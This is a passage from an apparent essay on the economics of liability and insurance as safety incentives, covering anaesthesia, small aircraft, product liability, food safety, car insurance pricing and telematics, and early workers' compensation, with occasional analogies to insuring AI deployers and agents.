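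The medical profession set its own standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted theirs in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists followed with national standards in 1986. These required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic and to keep checking the patient's breathing and circulation. Pulse oximetry became part of the national standards a few years later. Since courts judge doctors largely by professional custom, an anaesthetist who ignored the standards would also have found it harder to defend a malpractice claim. Frakes and Jena found this kind of change in standards more effective than changes in the threat of damages.

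Insurers contributed mainly information. The captive insurer of the Harvard hospitals saw that anaesthesia accounted for far more of its losses than the number of anaesthetists would suggest, and this helped to prompt the hospitals' review. Other insurers opened their files of closed claims to researchers from the Society, who could compare rare accidents from many hospitals and look for common causes. Some insurers also offered lower premiums to anaesthetists who used the new monitors. This discount was easy to administer because an insurer can check whether a hospital owns the equipment.

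Severe injuries became less common over the following years, and anaesthetists' premiums fell relative to those of other specialties. By 1988 the New Jersey insurer in Rolph's study charged anaesthetists $19,000 and general surgeons $25,000. It is hard to tell how much insurance contributed to the improvement, because the monitors, standards and discounts all arrived within a few years of each other, and deaths under anaesthesia had already been falling for decades. The discounts may have persuaded some hospitals to buy monitors sooner, but the profession was soon going to require them anyway.

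The use of claims files is the more distinctive contribution. Once a patient has sued, the insurer has to investigate what happened and keep a record of it, and in anaesthesia those records gave researchers enough accidents to study. Hyman and Silver's *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* describes a conventional wisdom that malpractice suits make care worse by encouraging doctors and hospitals to hide their mistakes. That may often be true of a doctor who fears a suit but has not yet been sued.

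## Product liability: small aircraft, consumer goods and food

American law makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. A product can be defective because its design is needlessly dangerous, because a particular unit was made incorrectly, or because it lacks a warning that users needed. Manufacturers can insure against these claims, as doctors do. But customers can stop buying a product with a bad reputation, and how they use it also affects the danger. When the law reduces a manufacturer's liability, users may become more careful, so a change in the accident rate alone doesn't show whether the products became safer.

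### Small aircraft after 1994

Light aircraft can fly for half a century, and crash victims could once sue the manufacturer however old the plane was. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. The 18-year period starts again for any part that is replaced. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits and started again soon after the act. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for it, even though their members would lose the right to sue.

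The act gave Helland and Tabarrok a way to measure how liability affects the people who own and fly planes. Suppose an accident would cost an owner $100,000, and an extra inspection costing $600 would cut the chance of one by a percentage point. The inspection prevents an expected loss of $1,000. An owner who expects to recover half of any loss from the manufacturer keeps only $500 of that benefit, so the inspection isn't worth buying. After the plane's eighteenth birthday the owner keeps the full $1,000 and buys it. In general:

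owner's benefit from a precaution = (1 − s) × reduction in the chance of an accident × loss

Here s is the share of the loss that the manufacturer pays. This liability acts as insurance for the owner. The manufacturer's benefit from a safer design has the same form, with s in place of 1 − s. Because the two shares add up to one, no division of the loss gives both sides the full incentive, a problem economists call double moral hazard.

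Cutting manufacturers' liability normally makes users more careful and manufacturers less careful, and the two effects are hard to separate. In this case the manufacturer had finished the plane at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change it, so any sudden change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, controlling for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture, and for changes that affected all planes in a given year. The right to sue ended for about two thirds of the fleet as soon as the act passed, and accidents among planes over 18 years old were 11.2% lower than the model would otherwise predict. A second test used only the years after the act, when planes reached 18 one by one, and gave a fall of 11.6%. When they tested 1987 as a false date for the act, they found no fall. A narrower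 comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a drop of about 15%, but it could have been chance. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the published version of the study, Tabarrok puts the reduction at 13.6%.

Owners and pilots also flew less and took more care. The proportion of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and the share of flying done at night fell by about two thirds, from a low base. Data on precautions existed only for planes that had crashed, whose owners and pilots were probably less careful than average. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone, where the pilot's habits should matter less. In this group, if the manufacturer was not liable, the pilot was more likely to have worn a seat belt and filed a flight plan, and the plane was more likely to have been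 inspected within the past year.

The breakdown by severity is less convincing. Only minor accidents fell, and these made up 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost entirely to produce an 11% reduction. Helland and Tabarrok consider that too large. They suggest that pilots already had strong reasons to avoid serious crashes, which is plausible, but the right to sue was presumably worth least in minor accidents. Their estimate that the act would have prevented 58 deaths in a year like 1993 assumes that deaths fell in line with accidents, which the breakdown does not support.

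Owners' insurers may have prompted some of the extra care. Passengers hurt in an old plane could no longer sue the manufacturer, so they had more reason to sue the pilot or owner. The owner's insurer could respond by raising the premium or requiring more training. Helland and Tabarrok's data don't include owners' insurance, so we can't tell how much insurers contributed.

An AI deployer that can pass its losses back to the developer is in roughly the same position as the aircraft owner. But a developer can keep changing its model after customers start using it, so ending the developer's liability could reduce safety more than ending Cessna's liability for a plane built in 1970.

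The 1994 act doesn't show whether liability had made manufacturers design safer planes. Two earlier studies, by Andrew Craig and Robert Martin, looked for such an effect and found none. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports Martin's finding that the industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for decades, but they fell more slowly after strict liability arrived around 1970, perhaps only because the easiest improvements had already been made.

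Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous. They find that rising liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to build planes at home, and homebuilt planes crash more often. The 90% estimate is probably the weakest part of the argument, since high interest rates and fuel prices also hurt aircraft sales in those years.

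### Did limits on lawsuits save 24,000 lives?

The same argument applies to anything that protects people. If liability makes medicines, smoke alarms and doctors more expensive, people buy less of them, and some die as a result. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, tested this using American state laws that limited injury suits between 1981 and 2000. They compared changes in the rate of accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in states with and without each kind of law, and adjusted for factors such as income, age and alcohol consumption. They estimate that the laws were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths in total.

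| Reform | Change in death rate, main estimate | Deaths, all states and years | Change in death rate, allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −5,242 | −2.2% |
| Stronger evidence needed for punitive damages | −2.6% | −11,798 | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | −16,841 | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest owed for the time before judgment | −4.9% | −9,060 | −1.7% |
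| Damages reduced by what the victim's own insurance paid | +4.7% | +14,160 | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about the victim's own insurance | +2.4% | +4,468 | −1.2% |

The last column comes from one of Rubin and Shepherd's robustness checks, which gives each state its own time trend in case accidents were already becoming rarer in the states that later limited lawsuits. With these trends included, the effect of limiting product liability, which had accounted for the largest single share of the lives saved, disappears. Applying the last column to the same states and years gives roughly 7,000 extra deaths instead of 24,000 fewer. That figure isn't reliable either, because most of the estimates behind it are statistically indistinguishable from zero and a state trend can absorb a real effect that builds up gradually. But the original result is weak evidence that limiting lawsuits saves lives, because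 one reasonable adjustment changes its sign.

Only two estimates in the last column are statistically significant, and the one for caps only barely. The stronger one links more deaths to laws that subtract the victim's own insurance payouts from the damages. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that injurers in those states sometimes pay nothing. So the estimate that remains strongest after the adjustment supports the traditional view that liability deters carelessness.

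The price mechanism also fits products badly. Manufacturers usually sell the same goods throughout the country, so a law in Ohio is unlikely to make smoke alarms cheaper only there. Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that companies price medicines and other safety products for a national market, and that their own estimates would miss any effect on those prices. The mechanism is more plausible for doctors, who can move. Rubin and Shepherd cite research finding that the number of emergency physicians grew faster in states that limited malpractice suits. However, they can't separate the effect of cheaper protection from the effect of victims taking more care, which Helland and Tabarrok tried to isolate.

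### Do customers and regulators already keep products safe?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that for widely sold products, liability adds too little safety to justify its cost. A company that sells a dangerous car loses customers and attracts regulators even if nobody sues, so only the safety that liability adds beyond those pressures should count as its benefit. They weigh this small gain against legal expenses, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

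Car buyers wanted electronic stability control, which helps stop cars from skidding, and manufacturers were fitting it before regulators made it compulsory. By contrast, if buyers don't understand the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, and regulators haven't noticed it, the threat of a lawsuit may be the only reason to add one. But a court may overlook the shield for the same reasons that buyers and regulators did.

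Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for products with few buyers. Like Trout, they distinguish harm to customers from harm to strangers. A bank whose chatbot misleads its customers may lose them, but an automated system may wrongly report someone to the police who was never a customer.

The evidence they cite consists mostly of studies that found no fall in accidents as lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. George Priest saw no change in general accident rates. John Graham found no effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which stayed essentially the same while suits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87.

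Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few crude studies can't justify abolishing a body of law. They point out that two earlier reviews of the same research were agnostic, and that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane has to stay in the air to be useful, so its manufacturer must solve the main safety problem even without liability. A vaccine manufacturer has few alternative designs to choose from. Toys, tools and kitchen appliances may be different, and Polinsky and Shavell concede that liability might improve the safety of the average product more than that of the products studied.

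Goldberg and Zipursky also object that the three sources of pressure depend on one another. Lawsuits uncover facts that journalists report and regulators act on, so abolishing liability could weaken both market pressure and regulation. Markets can also be slow. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. And if liability and regulation overlap, one could just as well cut back regulation instead of liability.

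Graham's case studies of five vehicle safety problems give some support to each side. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. But it contributed to most of them and sometimes brought them sooner, which matters a good deal when a defect kills people every month.

The measurements are poor. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, notes that Graham measured liability by counting published court decisions, although most suits settle. If a rule made manufacturers so afraid of trial that they settled every claim, there would be no decisions to count. Priest's figures included accidents unrelated to product defects. Some of these studies would probably still have detected a large reduction in injuries from defects, but they could all easily have missed a modest one.

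Geistfeld also gives reasons to doubt that customers alone can push manufacturers to make products safer. If a defect doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, users would need a very long time to notice from their own experience. Health insurance also makes buyers less willing to pay for safety, because the insurer pays for the injury and doesn't charge more to people who buy dangerous products. This weakens the market pressure on which Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies, although they count the spread of such insurance as a reason why victims have less need of damages.

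On balance, Goldberg and Zipursky show that the evidence is too weak to support abolishing product liability, but they offer little evidence that liability prevents many injuries. Neither side asks how far insurance had already removed the threat of liability, and accident rates alone don't show this.

### How insurers price a manufacturer's risk

Insurers commonly start by multiplying the manufacturer's sales by a rate that depends on the type of product and is higher for ladders than for shirts. Like premiums set by medical specialty, this affects a manufacturer's activity level but does little to raise its level of care. Suppose a company sells $2 million worth of saws a year and pays $5 per $1,000 of sales, or $10,000. It then fits a guard that raises the price of each saw by a tenth. If it sells as many saws as before, its sales rise to $2.2 million and, unless the insurer lowers the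 rate, its premium rises to $11,000 even though the saws are safer.

Frederick Sontag ran a company that made ignition systems for aircraft engines, from Piper Cubs to 747s. According to Sontag (1994), in *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation*, the company's liability insurance cost eight times as much per dollar of sales for general aviation as for other aviation markets. The difference probably had more to do with how often people sued over small planes than with the quality of the ignition systems. Such a price gives a manufacturer a reason to leave the market but little reason to improve the part.

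Geistfeld cites a 1977 government study that found insurers rarely based product liability premiums on the risk of the policyholder's products. He adds that by 1990 insurers commonly used pricing methods that responded to risk. The usual methods are experience rating and adjustments for an underwriter's opinion of the company's safeguards. But experience rating often responds late in product liability, because this year's claims may concern a design from twenty years ago.

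Large manufacturers increasingly avoided the problem by insuring less. Priest estimated that firms paid 4.9% of their liability costs themselves in 1970 and 51.7% in 1979, and Geistfeld thinks the share probably rose further in the 1980s. This makes it less likely that insurance explains why studies from the 1980s did not find safer products, at least among big companies. Any good behaviour by those companies is also weak evidence that insurers influenced them.

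### What reached the design engineers

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed people at nine large manufacturers for a 1983 study at RAND, a research organisation. According to Goldberg and Zipursky's summary, liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did, but often left it unclear what to change. In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, more than half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and about a fifth said they had decided against launching new products.

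Geistfeld considers the Egon Zehnder survey the most reliable of its kind because so many of the executives answered. Polinsky and Shavell leave such surveys out of their review because a company can add a safety feature without reducing accidents. They are right that the surveys can't establish how many injuries liability prevents, but a feature that a company added because of lawsuits is still evidence that the threat of liability influenced its designers, even though many of these companies had insurance.

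Whether it made the designs better is less clear. In the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), a contributor from the car industry complains that engineers who constantly have to defend old designs in court become wary of radical new safety features. The industry had an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits Eads and Reuter's finding. An engineer who knows only that lawsuits are expensive may reasonably stick to a familiar design.

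An insurer could in principle supply the missing detail, because it sees claims against many manufacturers and could tell a ladder company which joints fail most often. Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect this, and insurers' files did help anaesthetists in this way. But Geistfeld reports no survey result in which executives credited an insurer with a change in design. The surveys asked about liability, so executives may have had no reason to mention their insurers. Still, if insurers had been guiding the design of ordinary goods, one would expect some trace of it.

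Studies of share prices suggest another reason why insured companies paid attention. Kip Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that news of a product liability suit significantly reduced the value of the company's shares. Geistfeld reports that in this research the loss exceeded the direct cost of the suit or recall, and attributes the difference to lost reputation, which liability insurance doesn't cover.

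### Food: who inspects the farm?

Food producers often escape liability because their victims don't know what made them ill. Symptoms may take days to appear, and by then the patient has eaten many other foods. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2011 that contaminated food made 48 million Americans ill each year and killed 3,000. Very few of these cases lead to a claim. Claims come mainly from outbreaks, when laboratories find the same strain of bacteria in many patients and investigators trace it to one producer. A single farm can go for generations without an outbreak, so an insurer that wants to reward safety has to assess the farm's safeguards rather than its claims history.

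Liability insurers leave much of the inspection of food producers to others. In *Outbreak* (2019), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes how government agencies, large buyers and the courts share the work of keeping American food safe. Supermarkets commonly require their suppliers to pass an audit by a private company, which checks things like irrigation water, hand-washing by pickers and the cleaning of packing equipment. An insurer can ask to see the audit certificate at almost no cost, whereas sending its own inspector to a small farm could use up a good part of the premium.

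A safety certificate is useful to an insurer only if the audit behind it is reliable. In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 out of 100. An insurer that relied on that score would have considered the farm one of its safest customers. Within weeks people were falling ill from listeria, a dangerous bacterium, on the farm's melons. Of those people, 33 died, and the farm filed for bankruptcy the next year. The farm had paid for the audit itself, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient.

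Insurers tend to ask more questions when they sell contamination cover, which pays for a company's own losses when it has to recall food. They may want to see a written recall plan and know how quickly the company can trace a batch. These measures limit an outbreak by getting food off the shelves sooner, but they do less to prevent contamination. Contamination cover is also not liability insurance, so these questions are poor evidence of what liability insurers do.

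Nobody seems to have compared contamination or illness among growers whose liability insurers make different demands, so the effect of those demands on safety is unknown. An insurer's own inspection would probably help most on small farms that sell directly to the public, because no supermarket requires them to have an audit. But those farms also pay the smallest premiums, so the insurer has the least money to inspect them.

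## Car insurance: claims records and monitored driving

Drivers who cause an accident usually pay more for insurance at their next renewal, whereas a surgeon's premium depends mainly on specialty and a saw maker's on sales. If premiums can make insured people more careful, the effect should be visible among drivers. But drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a reason to be careful that no policy removes. A company that deploys an AI agent is rarely in physical danger from the agent's mistakes.

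### Compulsory cover and road deaths

From 1970 onwards, most American states made liability insurance compulsory for drivers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to test whether insurance makes drivers careless, with data on every state from 1970 to 1998. A new law leads some drivers to buy insurance however dangerous the roads are. It therefore gives a cleaner comparison than one between states with many and few uninsured drivers, where dangerous roads may themselves have led people to buy cover. Economists call a law used this way an instrumental variable.

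The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. In the main estimate, each one-point fall raised road deaths by 2%. Few studies compare people with and without liability insurance under the same liability rules, and on its face this one shows serious moral hazard.

An estimate that large is hard to believe. Suppose the newly insured 1% of drivers had been causing 1% of deaths. To raise total deaths by 2%, they would have to become three times as dangerous. Even if they had been three times as dangerous as the average driver before, they would have to become two thirds more dangerous. Many of them probably had few assets, so the threat of damages can't have restrained them much before they bought insurance.

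Cohen and Dehejia's other results don't fit their main estimate well either. If that estimate is right, compulsory insurance laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But their direct comparison found slightly fewer deaths with the laws than without them, though the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. That may be true, but it would also have lowered the main estimate, so it can't explain the gap. The two calculations may cover different years, since figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. Cohen and Dehejia also found fewer deaths in states that enforced the law more actively, even though checking insurance when owners registered their cars reduced the number of uninsured drivers.

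*On the Road Again* uses American data from 1982 to 2006 and finds that higher state minimums for liability cover were associated with higher death rates. The reason is not obvious, because a driver with no savings loses nothing more when damages exceed the policy limit, so raising the limit should hardly change how that driver behaves. The effect would have to come from drivers who had assets to lose and had bought only the minimum cover.

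### No-fault laws

Under ordinary liability rules, an injured person claims against the driver at fault, whose insurer pays. In a no-fault system, people claim on their own insurance regardless of who caused the crash, and the law restricts their right to sue. Sixteen American states had such a system by 1975. Careless drivers there faced fewer claims, so researchers can use these laws to test whether liability still deters drivers who are mostly insured.

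Cohen and Dehejia estimate that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if the laws applied nationwide. Deaths rose more where the law made it harder to sue. If the estimate is right, insurance had left a good part of liability's deterrent effect in place. But no-fault laws also raised the share of uninsured drivers by 3.1 percentage points, which by their other estimate should have cut deaths by about 6%. The loss of liability would then have had to raise deaths by about 12% to produce the net increase, so it is hard to accept both estimates in full.

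Other researchers disagree about whether deaths increased at all. Elisabeth Landes found an increase in 1982. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other American studies found no significant effect, while a 2001 study by David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss found an increase. Studies of Quebec, and of Australia and New Zealand, also found more deaths. In a Jotwell review, Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect and calls the evidence mixed.

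Part of the conflict comes from treating very different laws as the same. Quebec and New Zealand adopted pure no-fault, whereas every American no-fault state still allowed suits for more serious injuries. In some states the threshold for suing was so low that most injured people could still sue, so the law barely changed drivers' liability. Most American states that adopted no-fault also made insurance compulsory at the same time, and Cohen and Dehejia point out that earlier researchers hadn't separated the two changes. In most no-fault states, drivers also remained liable for damage to other people's cars, so a careless driver could still face a claim and a surcharge.

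The other problem is that road deaths were falling fast for unrelated reasons, so researchers have to estimate how far they would have fallen without no-fault. Quebec, for example, introduced no-fault in 1978 together with a licence that drivers could lose by collecting penalty points, and its road death rate halved over the next fifteen years. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant when they use only a four-year window around each law. A rise of a few per cent in deaths under no-fault is plausible, but the American evidence doesn't establish it.

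### What one claim costs a driver

French law sets the rules for experience rating, which Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2010) describe in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance*. Every driver has a coefficient that multiplies the insurer's base premium. It starts at 1, falls by 5% after each year without an at-fault accident and rises by 25% after each at-fault accident. It can't go below 0.5 or above 3.5.

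Suppose the base premium is €600 and a driver's coefficient has fallen to 0.80. The table compares the years after one at-fault accident with the same years without it, assuming no further accidents.

| Years after the accident | Coefficient with the accident | Coefficient without it | Extra premium that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | €144 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.72 | €137 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 | €117 |
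| 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 | €78 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | €0 |

The accident costs about €1,280 in extra premiums over fourteen years. The penalty is the same whether the driver dented a bumper or crippled a pedestrian, so it can exceed the cost of a small accident and still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a large one. Drivers therefore have a reason to pay for small accidents themselves, and claims can fall even when accidents don't. A driver who has already reached 0.5 pays nothing extra for a first at-fault accident.

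American insurers set their own surcharges, which state regulators review. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million customers of one large insurer. The average customer paid $380 for six months of liability cover and filed a liability claim about once in ten years. Such a claim cost the insurer roughly $3,300, and the insurer raised the customer's premium by 10–50% at the next renewal. If the surcharge lasted three years, the driver would pay an extra $228 to $1,140, or 7–35% of the cost of the average claim. In the earlier example, the property manager needed to keep 75% of the saving before a $30,000 reviewer was worth hiring. But slowing down in the rain is almost no trouble, so a driver may do it for a much smaller share of the saving.

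### Careful drivers or sorted drivers?

Several studies find that drivers with more generous cover have more accidents, but others find no link. A link could reflect moral hazard, where cover leads drivers to take less care, or adverse selection, where riskier drivers buy more cover. Data from a single point in time can't separate the two explanations, so researchers began to follow the same drivers over time.

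In 2003, Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean Pinquet used the French system to test whether drivers respond to price. Each accident multiplies the driver's coefficient, which makes the next accident more expensive. In the example, the first accident costs the driver €144 in the following year, and another one a year later would cost €180. A driver who responds to price should therefore become more careful after an accident, so among drivers of equal underlying risk, one claim should make the next less likely. Abbring and colleagues found no such pattern.

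This is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it may appear, because the test detects only a response to the change in the penalty, which in the example is €36 in the first year. Someone who always drives carefully to avoid the €144 would show no change after a claim.

Dionne and colleagues extended the test with French survey data from 1995 to 1997. Each year, drivers listed all their accidents, including those they hadn't reported to an insurer, and they stayed in the survey if they switched companies. This let the researchers consider a third possibility, that drivers learn from their accidents that they are bad risks and buy more cover before the insurer finds out. They found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers with less than fifteen years' experience, and also found learning among those with less than five. They found neither among drivers with more than fifteen years.

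Older drivers may have fixed habits. The pricing rules offer another possible explanation. A driver needs about fourteen claim-free years to bring the premium coefficient down from 1 to the minimum of 0.5, where the first accident doesn't raise it. One more accident would therefore have added little to many experienced drivers' premiums. Liability cover is compulsory in France, so the drivers in this study chose only whether to insure their own cars against damage. The results show that some drivers respond to what an accident will cost them, but they don't measure how liability insurance alone affects how carefully people drive.

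Dionne and colleagues report that similar tests in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands also found moral hazard. Newer drivers probably respond to what an accident costs them, though none of these tests shows how many accidents a surcharge prevents.

### Charging for traffic offences

Quebec's public insurer, which has a monopoly on cover for road injuries, charged all drivers a flat premium until 1992. That December, it began basing each driver's premium, which is paid every two years, on the penalty points they had collected for traffic offences over the previous two years. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011), Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues followed about 40,000 licence holders from 1983 to 1996 and estimated that the change cut traffic offences by 15%. Offences began to fall around August 1992, when the government announced the reform and most drivers' offences started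 counting towards the new premium.

The whole province changed at once, so there was no comparison group. The police may also have become more reluctant to give out points once points cost drivers more money, which would lower recorded offences even if nobody drove better. Dionne and Vanasse (1997) found in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile* that accidents also fell, which is harder to explain by lenient policing. Pinquet and colleagues also found that drivers became more careful as they collected points and came closer to losing their licence, so some of their care comes from a penalty that insurers cannot impose.

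A reform in China provides a better comparison. *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety* (Dionne and Liu, 2017) compares Shenzhen, which changed its pricing rules, with nearby Foshan, which didn't. In March 2011 Shenzhen widened the range of discounts and surcharges for past claims and required insurers to share claims records. In October it added surcharges of up to 50% for traffic offences, including 30% for drunk driving. Using a difference-in-differences design with 64,045 vehicles, Dionne and Liu found that the first change had no significant effect and the second cut at-fault claims by 15.1%.

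The first change was a poor test of claims-based pricing. In Shenzhen, a driver paid 0.6 times the base premium after a claim-free year and 0.7 times after a year with one claim. In Foshan the figures were 0.9 and 1.0. The first claim added a tenth of the base premium in both cities, so Shenzhen's drivers had no more reason than Foshan's to avoid it, though they did pay more for a second claim. The rule on sharing records probably mattered more, because drivers could previously escape a surcharge by switching insurers. Dionne and Liu suggest that the same loophole explains why Tunisia's earlier introduction of experience rating had no significant effect.

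The 15.1% estimate is also uncertain. It adjusts for the vehicle's age and value and for the premium its owner paid. But the reform itself changed premiums, and adjusting for something a policy changes can distort the estimate of the policy's effect. Without the adjustments, the fall is about 8%. Both estimates are statistically significant, and a surcharge for speeding gives nobody an additional reason to hide an accident, so some of the drop in claims is probably real.

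Offences have two advantages over claims as a basis for price. First, they are far more common. Quebec recorded about 17 offences a year per 100 drivers, compared with 1.4 accidents causing injury, so an insurer can learn more from a few years' record. Second, a driver who pays 30% more for drunk driving knows exactly what to stop doing, so Abraham and Sharkey's complaint that experience rating sends blunt signals applies less to offences.

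### Drivers who let the insurer watch

Most bad driving leads to neither a crash nor a fine, so an insurer needs a device in the car to observe it. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study offered one to new customers between 2012 and 2016. Customers plugged it in for up to six months, and it recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. It could beep when drivers did something that would lower their score, and the insurer also sent text messages and posted trip data online.

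Customers who agreed to the device immediately got a discount, averaging 4.6%. When monitoring ended, the insurer turned the recordings into a score, which set a discount or surcharge for all later renewals. The average discount was about 7%, or $44 on the average six-month premium of $632 for all kinds of cover. Customers knew which habits counted, but not the formula used to set the price. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* describes newer programmes that use phone apps or data from the car, with discounts ranging from zero to as much as 30–40%.

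Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, and that safer drivers disliked it less. Safer drivers could also expect a better score, so the volunteers were already safer on average before monitoring began.

To separate this selection from a change in behaviour, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers with and without the device. Volunteers had 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than after they sent it back. Since most had it for less than the full six months, this corresponds to a reduction of about 30% over a complete period. Claims showed no similar rise in the comparison group, customers who never had the device. The gap between the two groups also did not change in later periods, when nobody had a device.

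During the first six months, volunteers averaged 0.014 fewer claims than similar unmonitored customers. About 0.009 of this, or 64%, came from driving more safely while monitored, and the rest from a difference that already existed between the groups. Volunteers' driving scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. The best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. An insurer can therefore profit by using monitoring to find good drivers, even if the monitoring makes nobody safer.

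A 30% improvement is large for an expected discount of $44 every six months, although the discount lasted for as long as the customer stayed. The beeps and being watched may have caused part of the improvement, and Jin and Vasserman can't separate their effect from that of the discount. Some volunteers may also have driven less because mileage counted against them, in which case monitoring reduced their activity level as well as improving their care. People who expected to improve had more reason to volunteer, so the other 80–90% of customers would probably have improved less if monitored.

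The improvement in driving ended when the monitoring did. Customers had a strong reason to drive well for the six monitored months and almost none afterwards, because their later discount was already fixed. A case study by ICMIF, a federation of cooperative and mutual insurers, describes a Canadian app called Ajusto that moved to continuous scoring for this reason. Ajusto also scores phone use at the wheel, and the insurer adjusts the premium every year. Continuous scoring should preserve more of the improvement, as long as drivers keep noticing it.

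The insurer did not share the scores, so customers who left lost their discount. Jin and Vasserman's model predicts that if the law required the insurer to publish the scores, it would offer drivers less for being monitored, and fewer would agree to it. A surcharge for past claims, by contrast, deters careless driving only if every insurer can see the claims record. A regulator that wants both kinds of pricing may have to require insurers to share claims records while letting them keep monitoring data private.

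An insurer could monitor an AI agent much as it monitors a driver, because the agent's logs record near misses as well as losses. But a warning is useful only if someone can respond to it, so with an AI agent, as with a self-driving car, any improvement depends on what the company behind it does with the warnings.

### Crash tests and airbags

Insurers can also make crashes less deadly without changing how anyone drives. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. In 1995 it began publishing ratings of how well new cars protect people when part of the front hits a barrier, and it later added tests for side impacts and roof strength. Buyers and journalists pay attention to these ratings, so manufacturers redesigned cars to earn better ones. Insurers coordinated here through a body whose research benefits all of them, although Trout notes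 that sceptics of regulation by insurance often point to insurers' failure to coordinate.

The institute's researchers found that drivers of cars rated best in the frontal test were about 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated worst. People who choose highly rated cars may also drive more carefully, so the car's design may not account for the whole difference.

Insurers also fought for airbags in court. In 1977 the US government ordered manufacturers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1981 a new administration withdrew the order. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified the withdrawal. The government issued a revised rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress passed a law that required airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s. These insurers spent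 money to lower risks, although Avraham and Porat warn that insurers can profit from keeping risks high.

Insurers can take only limited credit for the fall in road deaths. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 610,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half and frontal airbags for about 7%. The estimate leaves out safer roads, drunk-driving laws and better emergency care. Pinquet and colleagues note that road death rates have fallen steadily across developed countries since the 1970s, and that France's fell by 40% in ten years. Much of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the institute.

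Manufacturers would probably have fitted airbags eventually, so the insurers sped up their adoption. By the 2010s airbags were saving more than 2,000 American lives a year. If the lawsuit and the lobbying brought airbags into general use even three years earlier, that saved several thousand lives. Consumer groups and safety campaigners pushed for the same rule and deserve part of the credit.

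## Workers' compensation: employers who pay for their own injury record

Employers pay more for insurance after their workers get hurt. Under workers' compensation, an employer owes the medical costs and part of the lost wages of workers injured on the job, whoever was at fault. In return, workers generally can't sue their employer for negligence. Most employers buy insurance to cover these costs.

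Before workers' compensation, injured workers in the United States had to sue their employer and prove negligence. They usually lost if they had known of the danger, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from about 1900 in which only half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. New York passed a compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed one between 1911 and 1921. Payments to accident victims then rose by 75–200% as a share of wages, according to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*.

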